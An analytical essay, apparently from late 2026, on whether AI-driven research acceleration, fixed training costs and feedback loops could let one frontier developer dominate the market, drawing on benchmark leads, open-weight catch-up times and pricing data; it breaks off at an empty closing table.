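There is better evidence that Anthropic keeps its methods private. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). This is the hoarding Kokotajlo described, although safety is part of the stated reason. Secrecy could stop rivals from copying Anthropic's methods, but they might still find them independently.

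### Where acceleration becomes an explosion

A developer whose AI speeds up its research already has the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion, but the loop may be too weak to keep accelerating progress by itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI progress that speeds up even with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. In the usual sense of the term, though, self-sustaining acceleration is already an explosion, so an argument that claims to do without one has to assume a weaker feedback loop.

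Their condition is that the product of three quantities is greater than one:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when it takes less training compute to reach the same capability. Each of the three quantities is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The first, the elasticity of algorithmic efficiency to research effort, is estimated at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year. The third, the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency, is estimated at 6.5. For the product of all three to exceed 1, the second, the elasticity of research productivity to capability, must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Capability is defined as the exponential of the ECI score, so each extra ECI point would have to make research at least 15%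 more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point, based on a fourfold rise in productivity as scores rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8. A gain of 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold rise. The fourfold figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's engineers, and the authors think it is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point is rising, so it could cross the threshold in the near future.

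Progress can speed up a lot even when the product, x, is below the threshold. In their model, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows 1/(1 − x) times as fast as it would without AI's help, provided that x and training compute stay constant and researchers and research compute grow at a steady rate. With a gain of 9% per point, x is about 0.59 and growth is about 2.4 times as fast. A doubling like the one METR found is therefore compatible with a loop well short of an explosion, but it doesn't prove that the loop is short of one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which derives a similar threshold, points out that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

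A more useful test of self-sustaining acceleration than full automation is whether progress would keep speeding up if the developer stopped adding people and chips. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI could do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues add that even full automation need not make acceleration self-sustaining if new ideas become harder to find or if compute or data run short. METR found that compute growth had not increased, but this doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because steady growth in compute still contributes to progress.

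Under the same formula, a lead is easier to extend close to the threshold. If x is 0.6 for the leader and 0.5 for its rival, and everything else is equal, the leader's efficiency grows 25% faster than the rival's. If the values are 0.9 and 0.8, it grows twice as fast, although the difference in x is the same. Public ideas would reduce both advantages. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect that small differences in technical skill could open large gaps in power during a self-sustaining acceleration.

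But they think AI might speed up work that is easy to check, such as improving algorithms, software and mathematics, more than it speeds up broader abilities. A developer could then be far ahead on benchmarks but only slightly ahead in the abilities it would need to dominate a market or defeat an army.

A developer could use AI to raise its private share of progress without an intelligence explosion, as long as its feedback loop stays stronger than its rivals' but below the threshold for an explosion. This may not last, because the loop gets stronger as the models improve. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. If the loop keeps getting stronger, a developer may have only a short time to build a large lead before the loop crosses the threshold.

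## Why the market for frontier models might support only one firm

A developer could become dominant without doing faster research than its rivals if they cannot earn back the cost of competing with it. Training a frontier model has a high upfront cost, while serving each extra customer costs comparatively little. A market with such costs can have room for only one firm at any speed of progress.

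### One fixed cost or several

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it at lower total cost than two or more firms. Suppose a developer spends F a year on training and c on each customer. Serving q customers then costs

F + cq

Two developers that split the same customers spend more in total than one developer serving them all, because each has to train its own model. If training a model costs $10 billion and serving each of a billion customers costs $20, one firm spends $30 per customer and two firms together spend $40.

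By this definition, any product with a fixed cost and a constant serving cost is a natural monopoly, including most software. Yet many kinds of software have several sellers, because customers pay enough to cover every seller's fixed cost. The number of firms a market can support depends on how the fixed cost F compares with the margin, which is what customers pay beyond the cost of serving them.

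Suppose the margin across the whole market is 60 billion dollars a year. If each developer must spend 10 billion a year on training, the market can support at most six. If each must spend 40 billion, it can support only one, because two would need 80 billion between them. That firm would make 20 billion a year in profit, but a newcomer would lose money unless it took two-thirds of the market.

These are upper limits, because they hold the 60 billion constant and competition usually lowers prices. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, two firms with identical models and plenty of capacity undercut each other until the price equals c, and neither recovers any of F. Foreseeing this, a newcomer will stay out even if F is small. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect competition to push the price of using frontier models towards the cost of running them, because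 the models are largely undifferentiated and customers can switch cheaply. Prices that low would not cover training, so some developers would have to leave the market or find another source of income.

Developers that have already built a frontier model may be slow to leave the market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries*, a study of 31 chemical products, found more producers where sunk costs were high relative to variable costs, after controlling for market size and the cost of entry. This fits the idea that firms which can't get their money back by leaving will stay as long as the price covers their running costs. The effect is probably weaker for a frontier model than for a chemical plant, because a better model may replace it within months, and its developer then has to decide whether to pay the fixed cost of development, F, again.

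### When firms choose how much to spend

Developers choose how much to spend on training, and a larger market gives them a reason to spend more. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, the economist John Sutton distinguished entry costs that the technology requires, such as the cost of a basic plant, from costs that firms choose to take on to win customers, such as advertising. He called the second kind endogenous sunk costs.

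In a simple version of the theory, firms choose how much to sell, and customers spend a total of S whatever the price. With N firms, each has sales of S/N and keeps a fraction 1/N of that as its margin, which comes to S/N². Firms enter until this margin only just covers F, so

N = √(S/F)

If customers spend $160 billion a year and F is $10 billion, the market supports four firms. If spending grows to $640 billion and F doesn't change, it supports eight. But if the firms compete for the larger market by raising F to $40 billion, the number stays at four, and if they raise it to $160 billion, only two can survive. Growth brings in more firms only if F grows more slowly than the market.

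Whether firms escalate depends on how much they gain by outspending the others. Sutton applied the idea to research and development in a 1998 book, using a parameter he called alpha. Vahaly's review of the book describes alpha as the ratio of a new entrant's profitability to the research spending of existing firms. Suppose ten small labs spend a billion dollars each and split a margin of 60 billion equally, so each makes 5 billion after training costs. A newcomer that spends 20 billion and captures half of the margin makes 10 billion, and the small labs must then match its spending or shrink. If the same spending captures only a quarter of the margin, the newcomer loses 5 billion, so it has no reason to outspend the small labs.

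General-purpose models probably give an advantage to the firm that spends the most, because one training run can improve coding, legal research and customer service at once. If each field needed its own research programme, money spent on one would win customers only in that field.

The theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration. Sutton (2007), in *Market Structure*, calls this the "bounds approach". The theory could explain why a market worth trillions of dollars would not have fifty frontier developers. It is a much weaker argument for a single developer, since two or three large ones would fit it just as well.

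### Competition for the market

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) makes the best-known case that AI tends towards natural monopoly. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Besides the high fixed cost and low serving cost, the paper points to economies of scope, meaning that one company can adapt a single model to both holiday planning and debugging for less than two companies would spend on separate models. In a footnote, Vipra and Korinek say that a single producer would in principle be efficient, because training several large models for the same tasks duplicates costs, but would also have a great deal of market power.

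They limited the claim to the most capable models. Behind the frontier, where chips and engineers are easier to get, they expected intense competition. Even at the frontier, they thought the market might have "a single, or a small number of, producers".

Firms usually compete within a market, each taking some of the customers. When a market has room for only one firm, they compete for the market itself, and the winner takes nearly all of it. Vipra and Korinek add that foundation models have so many uses that their developers might, in the extreme case, be competing for the entire economy. A developer could start by selling a model to software companies, law firms and shops, and later offer the services those businesses provide.

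*When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a July 2026 newsletter article, says that a developer with a long lead would do best to sell its model at a high markup, but one with a narrow lead might do better to keep the model to itself and build products that its competitors can't match. The developer would then give up the income from selling access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has disavowed that strategy.

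A firm competing for the market may also sell below cost to drive others out, as Vipra and Korinek warn. The tactic pays only if the firm can raise prices later without attracting new rivals. The winner may also change with each generation of models, in which case the market has one leading seller at any moment but no firm with lasting dominance.

By the time Korinek and Vipra revised their argument in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the market had gone from having a clear leader to fierce competition. They did not take this as proof that monopoly was unlikely, because digital platform markets had also gone through years of new entry and heavy losses before only one or a few firms were left. The hope of being one of those survivors had drawn so many firms in. Price wars are therefore poor evidence for or against an eventual monopoly.

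In the revised account, rising training costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, but better models also make the market larger. Korinek and Vipra said it was unclear whether training costs or the market would grow faster, and cited an estimate that spending on training compute had roughly tripled each year. The table starts from the earlier example's $60 billion margin and $10 billion fixed cost, and uses invented growth rates.

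| Year | Room for firms if the margin doubles and F triples each year | Room for firms if the margin triples and F doubles each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 20 |

A modest difference in growth rates would turn a market for six firms into a monopoly in three years. By then training costs, F, would be 270 billion dollars a year, so this growth can't continue for long. As Korinek and Vipra point out, no sector can outgrow the economy forever, and training costs should grow more slowly as they take up a larger share of the economy.

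### Loops that could widen a lead

Even if F leaves room for two or three firms, one of them might still take over because success brings further success. Usage data is the usual example. Users' questions and ratings help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) has an economic model in which the market tips towards natural monopoly once this feedback is strong enough relative to how fast data loses its value. According to the paper, early AI, which developers trained on fixed public datasets, was below that threshold, but human feedback and synthetic data (training data that AI systems generate) should push the industry past it.

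Synthetic data seems to fit this argument badly, since a developer with enough compute can make it without customers. Korinek and Vipra also say that usage data is not the main source of improvement in foundation models. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if returns to extra data fall quickly enough.

For example, suppose the leader has 100 million rated conversations and the follower has 10 million, and a given percentage increase in a firm's stock of conversations always improves its model by the same amount. Another 10 million conversations would improve the follower's model about seven times as much as the leader's. But if the leader has ten times as many customers, and so collects 100 million new conversations while the follower collects 10 million, both stocks double and the gap in quality stays the same.

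The data a customer supplies may matter more than the data a developer trained on. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans considers separate markets for training data, input data and AI predictions. A hospital's patient records are input data when a model uses them to suggest a diagnosis, and the hospital can take those records to another developer.

Revenue might create a stronger feedback loop than data. The firm with the most customers can spend the most on training, which gives it a better model and more customers. Suppose that two firms put their whole margin into training, and that the ratio of their market shares in the next round equals the ratio of their spending raised to some power. If the power is 1.5, a firm that starts with 60% of the market has about 80% after three rounds. If it is 0.5, the same firm falls to about 51%. The leader's share grows only when the power is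 above one, which means that spending 10% more than a rival brings in more than 10% more business.

Outside money can break this loop, because an investor or a rich parent company can pay for the follower's next model whatever its current sales are. Korinek and Vipra took the rise of xAI, which reached the top three on one leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could contest the market. Money may not be enough, though. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), only five companies had been able to spend the billions that a cutting-edge model costs, and three of them were doing so without success. The risk of spending F and ending up with a mediocre model deters newcomers, but a rich incumbent faces it too and can waste its advantage.

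The loop would be much stronger in a financial crash, when a developer would have to fund itself from its earnings. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals. A slump could therefore concentrate the market even if AI were improving slowly or not at all.

Talented researchers also tend to gather where others already are. Korinek and Vipra say researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and colleagues they can learn from, so a newcomer usually has to pay extra to hire them. But some still leave for a better offer or because they disagree with the company's direction. They take what they know with them, and some start rivals, as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic did. If AI takes over more of the research, attracting talent may matter less, and the advantage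 would shift to whichever company has the best internal models.

### Customers who find it hard to leave

Narayanan and Kapur think AI developers will escape low prices by making it harder for customers to switch. They compared AI with six capital-intensive industries, including railroads, electricity and aviation, and found that the firms that built infrastructure rarely kept much of the value it created. Airlines typically keep 2–4% of their revenue as net profit. Enterprise software has had gross margins of 75% or more for decades, partly because customers build their work around it. Among the infrastructure businesses, cloud computing kept more of the value it created by becoming more like software, and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, did so through a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips.

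Like software companies, an AI developer could place its own engineers with a client, connect its model to the client's databases and build the client's procedures around its agents. Each new connection would raise the cost of switching, so a rival would have to offer a better model and also pay for the move. The cost would fall if models used common standards, or if AI agents became good enough to do the migration themselves.

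Personal agents, which shop, book and deal with messages for people, could make it similarly hard for consumers to switch. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, writes that companies want to offer one assistant as the only interface people need for most of their digital lives. After a few years, such an agent would have built up information about its user's contacts, habits and past purchases that a new agent would have to gather from scratch. Google, Microsoft and Meta can also connect their agents to products people already use, such as email and calendars, and steer users of those products towards the agents.

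Lock-in protects the second-largest firm as well as the largest, because it keeps each firm's customers from leaving. A user's history with an agent makes it more useful to that user but not much better for anyone else. If three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of users and nobody ever switches, the shares stay at 50, 30 and 20. For one firm to take the whole market, new users would have to prefer the largest firm's agent, perhaps because shops and booking services connect to that one first. Colville says that all the major AI companies have released personal agents since mid-2026, and he fears an oligopoly as well as a monopoly. Lock-in would weaken if users could export their history to a rival.

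### Buyers who need the best model

For many tasks, a customer wants a model that is good enough. Once several models can summarise a meeting accurately, there is little reason to pay extra for the best one. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in 2026, in *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, that contests are different. If criminals attack a bank with a very powerful model, the bank probably needs one at least as good to defend itself, and neither side can risk falling behind.

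He wrote this after Anthropic had delayed the wide release of its model Mythos because of the model's skill at hacking. He expected the same pressure in financial trading, litigation, fraud prevention and competitive advertising, where a model loses value when the opponent gets a better one. A bank that expects to lose 500 million dollars a year if attackers have a better model would pay up to that amount for a small improvement, even though its old model was good enough against last year's attackers.

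If many customers are in this position, a small lead in quality brings in a lot of revenue, which makes the condition for a self-reinforcing revenue loop easier to meet. Developers also gain more from outspending all their rivals on training, so F rises as the market grows.

Smith was worried about a few giant companies, and at the time he saw two. His argument doesn't show why only one would survive, because the bank only has to match its attackers. If two developers sell equally good models, the bank can use either, so the developers have to compete on price again. A careful defender might buy both, since one could find weaknesses that the other misses. Smith also conceded that if progress slows, fast followers may catch up and drive margins down. This is a problem for an argument about gradual progress, because buyers gain less from having the newest model when the frontier moves slowly.

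Being first may not help much either. Smith (January 2026) pointed out in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* that Yahoo lost its early lead on the internet and that BlackBerry, Motorola and Nokia lost the smartphone race. Both industries thrived without them.

### Second suppliers and cheaper models

Buyers can keep a market competitive by refusing to depend on one seller. Vipra and Korinek say that if a provider withdrew access to its model, it could be catastrophic for businesses built on it. Such a business has good reason to pay for a second supplier even if the first is slightly better.

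Software can also choose a supplier for each question. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer et al., 2025) proposes a system in which "judge" models assess what other models are good at and a "router" sends each query to the most suitable one. A legal question might go to a specialised legal model, and simple arithmetic to a very cheap one. Several of the paper's authors work for Martian, a company that develops routers, but the paper concedes that most people still choose a single model because it is easier.

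Routing would hurt a dominant firm mainly by moving its easy queries to cheaper models. If those queries accounted for 80% of the $60 billion margin, the frontier developers would have $12 billion left to share. That wouldn't cover even one developer's fixed cost of $40 billion, so the developer would have to spend less on training or find other income.

Imitation also reduces what a follower has to spend. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, as Stanford researchers did with Alpaca, which they trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Vipra and Korinek cite later research which found that such imitations did well on general questions but lacked the breadth and depth of the leading models. That evidence is from 2023 and concerns small models. But if a follower could get most of the leader's quality for a tenth of F, the 60 billion dollar market would have room for one developer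 with a fixed cost of 40 billion and up to five imitators. Whether the leader could still recover its 40 billion would depend on how long it had before the imitations appeared.

The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability also falls over time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. At that rate, a model that takes $9 billion of compute to train now would take about $1 billion in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. Last year's frontier is therefore unlikely to stay a natural monopoly. A monopoly at the frontier would cover only customers who need something better than a cheap copy of an older model, so the case for a single firm depends heavily on Smith's contests.

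### Four futures for the market

Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, sets out scenarios in *Who Wins AI?* (2026) that vary along two of these conditions: how interchangeable models will become and how much capital a developer will need to build a competitive one.

| Future | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | What the market looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | More companies catch up, and value moves to applications and distribution |
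| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | A few large companies sell much the same thing, and value concentrates in infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose models | Low | Different developers lead in different fields |
| Big AI | No | High | Only developers with enormous capital can reach the frontier |

Low capital requirements make it hard for one firm to dominate, because its profits attract new competitors. In the third scenario, a developer might become unbeatable in medicine or engineering, but it wouldn't control most of the frontier market.

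In the second scenario, if models are identical and F is high, a single seller could remain, because a second would start a price war that neither could afford. But if the remaining seller charged much more than its average cost, F/q + c, a rival with enough capital could undercut it, and customers could switch at once. The rival might hesitate, knowing that the incumbent could cut its price as soon as the rival had spent F. A monopoly is therefore possible when models are interchangeable, but it would be hard for the monopolist to raise its price without losing its position.

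This leaves Big AI as the most likely scenario for lasting market dominance. Gahntz says it is the only one of the four that justifies frontier developers' high valuations. Even there, he expects "oligopoly profits" shared among a few firms. Suppliers of chips and computing capacity do well in all four scenarios.

Models can differ in two ways, which have opposite effects on the number of firms the market can support. If one model is better at coding and another at legal work, each developer has customers who prefer its product, and both can charge enough to survive. If every customer agrees that one model is best at everything, the other developers can compete only by charging less, and they may not earn enough to pay for another attempt at building a frontier model. The market becomes a monopoly only in the second case, and only if the fixed cost of developing a frontier model is too high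 for the nearest rival to cover. Even then, a parent company willing to lose tens of billions of dollars a year could keep the rival going.

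## What competition among frontier developers has looked like

By August 2026, the market for frontier models lacked two signs that it was heading towards a single firm, a growing lead for one developer and the exit of its rivals. Three companies had taken turns having the most capable model, and at least six others were less than a year behind. However, the top two were pulling away from the rest, and scores on capability tests don't show whether any of these companies could pay for its next model without investors.

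### Who has held the record

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests. Epoch AI fits one statistical model to all the results, so it can compare AI systems that were tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Developers may report only flattering results, so Epoch also runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards. Epoch can't fully correct for developers tuning their models to well-known benchmarks.

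OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and none stayed there for 100 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead on Epoch AI's index had "changed hands 17 times". A later edition of the index also has 17 new leading models over the period, but only nine took the record from another company. The other eight were OpenAI models replacing OpenAI models. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ever led. Between 29 February 2024 and 9 June 2026, OpenAI held the record for about 80% of the time, Anthropic for 15% and Google for 5%.

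The two editions differ on the last change. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in the later edition and 0.3 points below it in the earlier one. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

The table shows how long other companies took to beat each of seven OpenAI records, using the later edition. This measures a company's lead better than its time at the top does, because a company can replace its own record every month and still have a rival just behind it.

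| OpenAI model | Score | First model from another company to score higher | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | Claude 3 Opus | Almost 12 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 3 months |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | About 7 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | About 3 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 | About 4 months |
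| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | 158.6 | Claude Fable 5 | About 3 months |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 | About 7 weeks |

Some of these times depend on tiny differences. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 12 weeks, and Claude Opus 4.6 came within 0.1 points of GPT-5.2 Pro after eight. But Epoch says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Even GPT-4's year at the top ended with Claude 3 Opus ahead by just 0.3 points.

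Since late 2024, OpenAI has usually led the next company by about three or four months, with no sign that the lead is growing. A lead of that length would be about enough for a decisive strategic advantage only at the fastest pace Kokotajlo considered.

### Two leaders and a group of followers

The two giants that Smith saw in April 2026 were leaving others behind. According to *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, Meta and xAI, until recently at or near the frontier, seemed unable to keep up. The post also quotes the economist Jason Furman, who thought that "the leading edge of A.I. has become fiercely competitive". The scores in Epoch AI's later edition give some support to both of them. Here is each company's best model on the same date in two successive years:

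| Company | Best score, 2 August 2025 | Points behind the leader | Best score, 2 August 2026 | Points behind the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 143.0 | 4.5 | 162.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 147.5 | 0 | 161.7 | 0.8 |
| Moonshot | 140.6 | 6.9 | 157.3 | 5.2 |
| Alibaba | 144.8 | 2.7 | 156.4 | 6.1 |
| Google | 145.8 | 1.7 | 154.6 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 5.5 | 154.4 | 8.1 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 14.5 | 154.3 | 8.2 |
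| xAI | 146.9 | 0.6 | 153.9 | 8.6 |

The gap between first and third place tripled, from 1.7 points to 5.2. At 14 points a year, it grew from about six weeks of progress to more than four months. The choice of date exaggerates this growth, because OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the first snapshot and moved 4.2 points ahead of third place. Even so, the top two were further ahead of the rest in 2026. xAI fell from second to eighth, which is consistent with Smith's remark.

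But Meta, the furthest behind in 2025, closed almost half of its gap, and all eight companies ended up within nine points of each other, or about seven months of progress. Moonshot, a Chinese company, rose from seventh to third. Fixed costs may be pushing companies out of first place, but they had not yet forced any of these eight to stop competing.

Google's position may reflect timing more than ability, since its best-scoring model in August 2026 dated from February. By November, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, reported that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence". In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a tie for first place on its index between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In November, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in second place. The index uses different tests from Epoch's, so its scores can't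 be added to the table, but they don't suggest that either company had pulled far ahead of the other.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Customers don't need a second frontier developer if they can run a nearly equal open-weight model themselves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

In a May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson estimated that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the highest-scoring open-weight model and counted back to the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap rose to six months when they required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

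They also found an average gap of eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At the usual 14 points a year, that is about seven months of progress, so four months is the low end of what the same data can support.

The gap is probably larger on unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference could come from hosting companies configuring open models badly, which lowers their scores, though the post describes several of its main sources as careful about this. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

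The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the most detailed measurements, but only for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI gave it five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. At all four difficulty levels, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

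AISI also tested the models' ability to attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

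AISI's range of four to seven months is down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap in general capability had also narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months according to external data. Epoch's estimate rose slightly, from three months for the period up to October 2025 to four months in early 2026. The methods and tasks differ, so it isn't clear whether the general gap is growing or shrinking.

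In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't expect its result to predict how soon open-weight models will match them. If that takes much longer, the seven-month figure will have come from a period when catching up was easier. Moonshot planned to publish its Kimi K3 as an open-weight model at the end of July. On general scores, which give an early hint, it placed above the leading model of February 2026 and below the one that replaced it on 5 March. On Epoch's stricter test, that is a lag of almost five months, measured at release, when the gap is smallest.

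These figures matter for whether a leader can recover its training costs. In the earlier example, the market has a margin of $60 billion a year and a frontier model costs $40 billion. A developer with the whole market would need eight months to break even. If a cheap equivalent appeared after six months and all its customers left immediately, it would be $10 billion short. A real leader would release a better model before then, and many customers would move to that model instead of the cheap equivalent, but the leader would have to pay for the new model too.

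The lags also don't show how the followers caught up. They could have trained on the leaders' outputs, used published research or made the same discoveries themselves. A leader could protect itself by restricting access to its models if followers relied mainly on training on their outputs, but not if they were making their own discoveries.

### Revenue does not simply follow capability

By April 2026, OpenAI had held the ECI record since December. Yet *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* reported that Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI in revenue, or soon would. It attributed this to Anthropic's focus on selling to businesses, which were paying for coding agents, while OpenAI had built a consumer brand. The post also cited reports that Anthropic's computing costs were much lower than OpenAI's, and that OpenAI's projections depended on winning back business customers.

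This counts against the idea that the best model earns the most money, which then pays for an even better one. The company with the record was apparently falling behind in revenue, because the choice of customers mattered more than a few points of capability.

The comparison was a second-hand estimate, though, and wasn't based on audited accounts. Revenue figures for AI companies are also often run rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Suppose a company's monthly revenue rises steadily from $2 billion in January to $4 billion in June. Its run rate in June is $48 billion, but it has taken in only $18 billion in those six months. A run rate also leaves out costs, so it can't show whether a company can pay for its next training run.

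A developer's market share depends on whether one counts customers or revenue. If one developer has 500 million consumers who pay an average of $20 a year, and another has 100,000 business customers who pay $150,000 each, the second has 60% of their combined revenue but almost none of the customers. Revenue matters more for a monopoly based on fixed costs, because it pays for training. The number of users matters more if the monopoly depends on personal agents that people find hard to leave.

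### Falling prices and expensive frontier models

The price of matching an existing model has fallen very quickly. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times the $0.28 cost of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was released five months later and did about equally well on the short tasks. AISI used developers' advertised prices and ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual costs may vary.

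The newest frontier models can become more expensive even as the price of a given level of quality falls. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task ($3.26 against $7.63). But it cost about 60% more per task than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored six points lower. OpenAI charged more for each token, the small unit of text by which developers bill, and Astra's lower token use offset only part of that increase.

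Comparisons by task can still mislead, because a failed attempt costs money too. The cost of a completed task is

price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

A model that is cheaper per attempt can cost more per completed task if it fails often. For example, a model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time costs $5 per completed task, while one that costs $3 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time costs $4. If an employee also has to check each attempt, at $10 per check, the costs rise to $30 and about $17. AISI's comparison avoids this problem by including only tasks that both models always solved, but those are also the tasks on which an open-weight model looks best.

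Low prices are good evidence of lasting competition only if they cover the cost of training. Prices alone can't show whether they do, since a cut may reflect cheaper computing, a smaller margin or a larger subsidy from investors.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

All these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition. Anthropic's delayed model Mythos is an example. Epoch's table lists an early version of Mythos Preview without a score, so GPT-5.5 Pro counted as the leader that April, though Anthropic may have been level or ahead.

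Withholding a model hides a lead only if the leader does it for longer than its followers:

true lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader and the follower both wait three months before releasing a model, the public lead equals the true lead. If the leader waits six months and the follower waits one, a public lead of two months means a true lead of seven. Developers of open-weight models may have less reason to wait, since many of them are trying to win users from better-known companies. If so, the true gap between open and closed models is larger than any published estimate.

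Release delays are hard to compare because a model has no single finishing date. A developer may have a capable early version but still spend months making it safe, reliable or cheap enough to sell. Counting from the first internal test gives a longer hidden lead than counting from the day the model was ready for customers.

The value of a hidden lead depends on the kind of dominance a developer seeks. In the market, a developer that keeps a model secret loses sales and gets nothing in return until the model speeds up its research or improves its other products. For gaining power over states, a hidden lead of a few months could be more useful than a public one, because rivals and governments wouldn't know they needed to respond.

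### Lasting competition or a phase before a bust

Leads have been short and rivals have caught up quickly, which is strong evidence against the claim that the developer with the best model will automatically pull away. OpenAI had the best-scoring model for most of the two years after early 2024, but its nearest rival matched it by the end of that period. If feedback from data or revenue were strong enough to create a monopoly by itself, some sign of that should have appeared by then.

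Frequent releases, price cuts and changes of lead are weaker evidence against the argument from fixed costs. Suppose five developers each spend $40 billion a year on training, in a market with a total annual margin of $100 billion. Investors cover the $100 billion shortfall, while the developers release new models every few weeks, cut their prices and take turns having the best model. If the investors stop paying, the market can support only two developers at that level of spending, and no one could have predicted this from the capability scores.

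Wheeler, writing for Brookings in November 2026, suggests that regulators would have to act early to stop a railroad-style bust from concentrating the market. The comparison with railroads works best for physical assets. A competitor can use a bankrupt railroad's track for decades, and a surviving AI developer could cheaply buy a bankrupt rival's data centres, along with its customer contracts. But the rival's models would lose much of their value within a year if models kept improving at the pace of the past two years, and its researchers could join another company or start one.

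A crash might favour Google and Meta over a more capable developer that depends on outside money, because they can pay for AI out of their advertising businesses. The buyer of a failing developer could therefore be a company with a weaker model. Several companies with strong finances would probably want its assets, which makes two or three survivors more likely than one. A regulator could also refuse to let the largest of them buy the next largest, though refusing is harder if the failing company would otherwise close.

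Both accounts fit the record up to 2026. Later figures could separate them:

| Measure | Trend that favours lasting competition | Trend that favours consolidation |
| --- | --- | --- |
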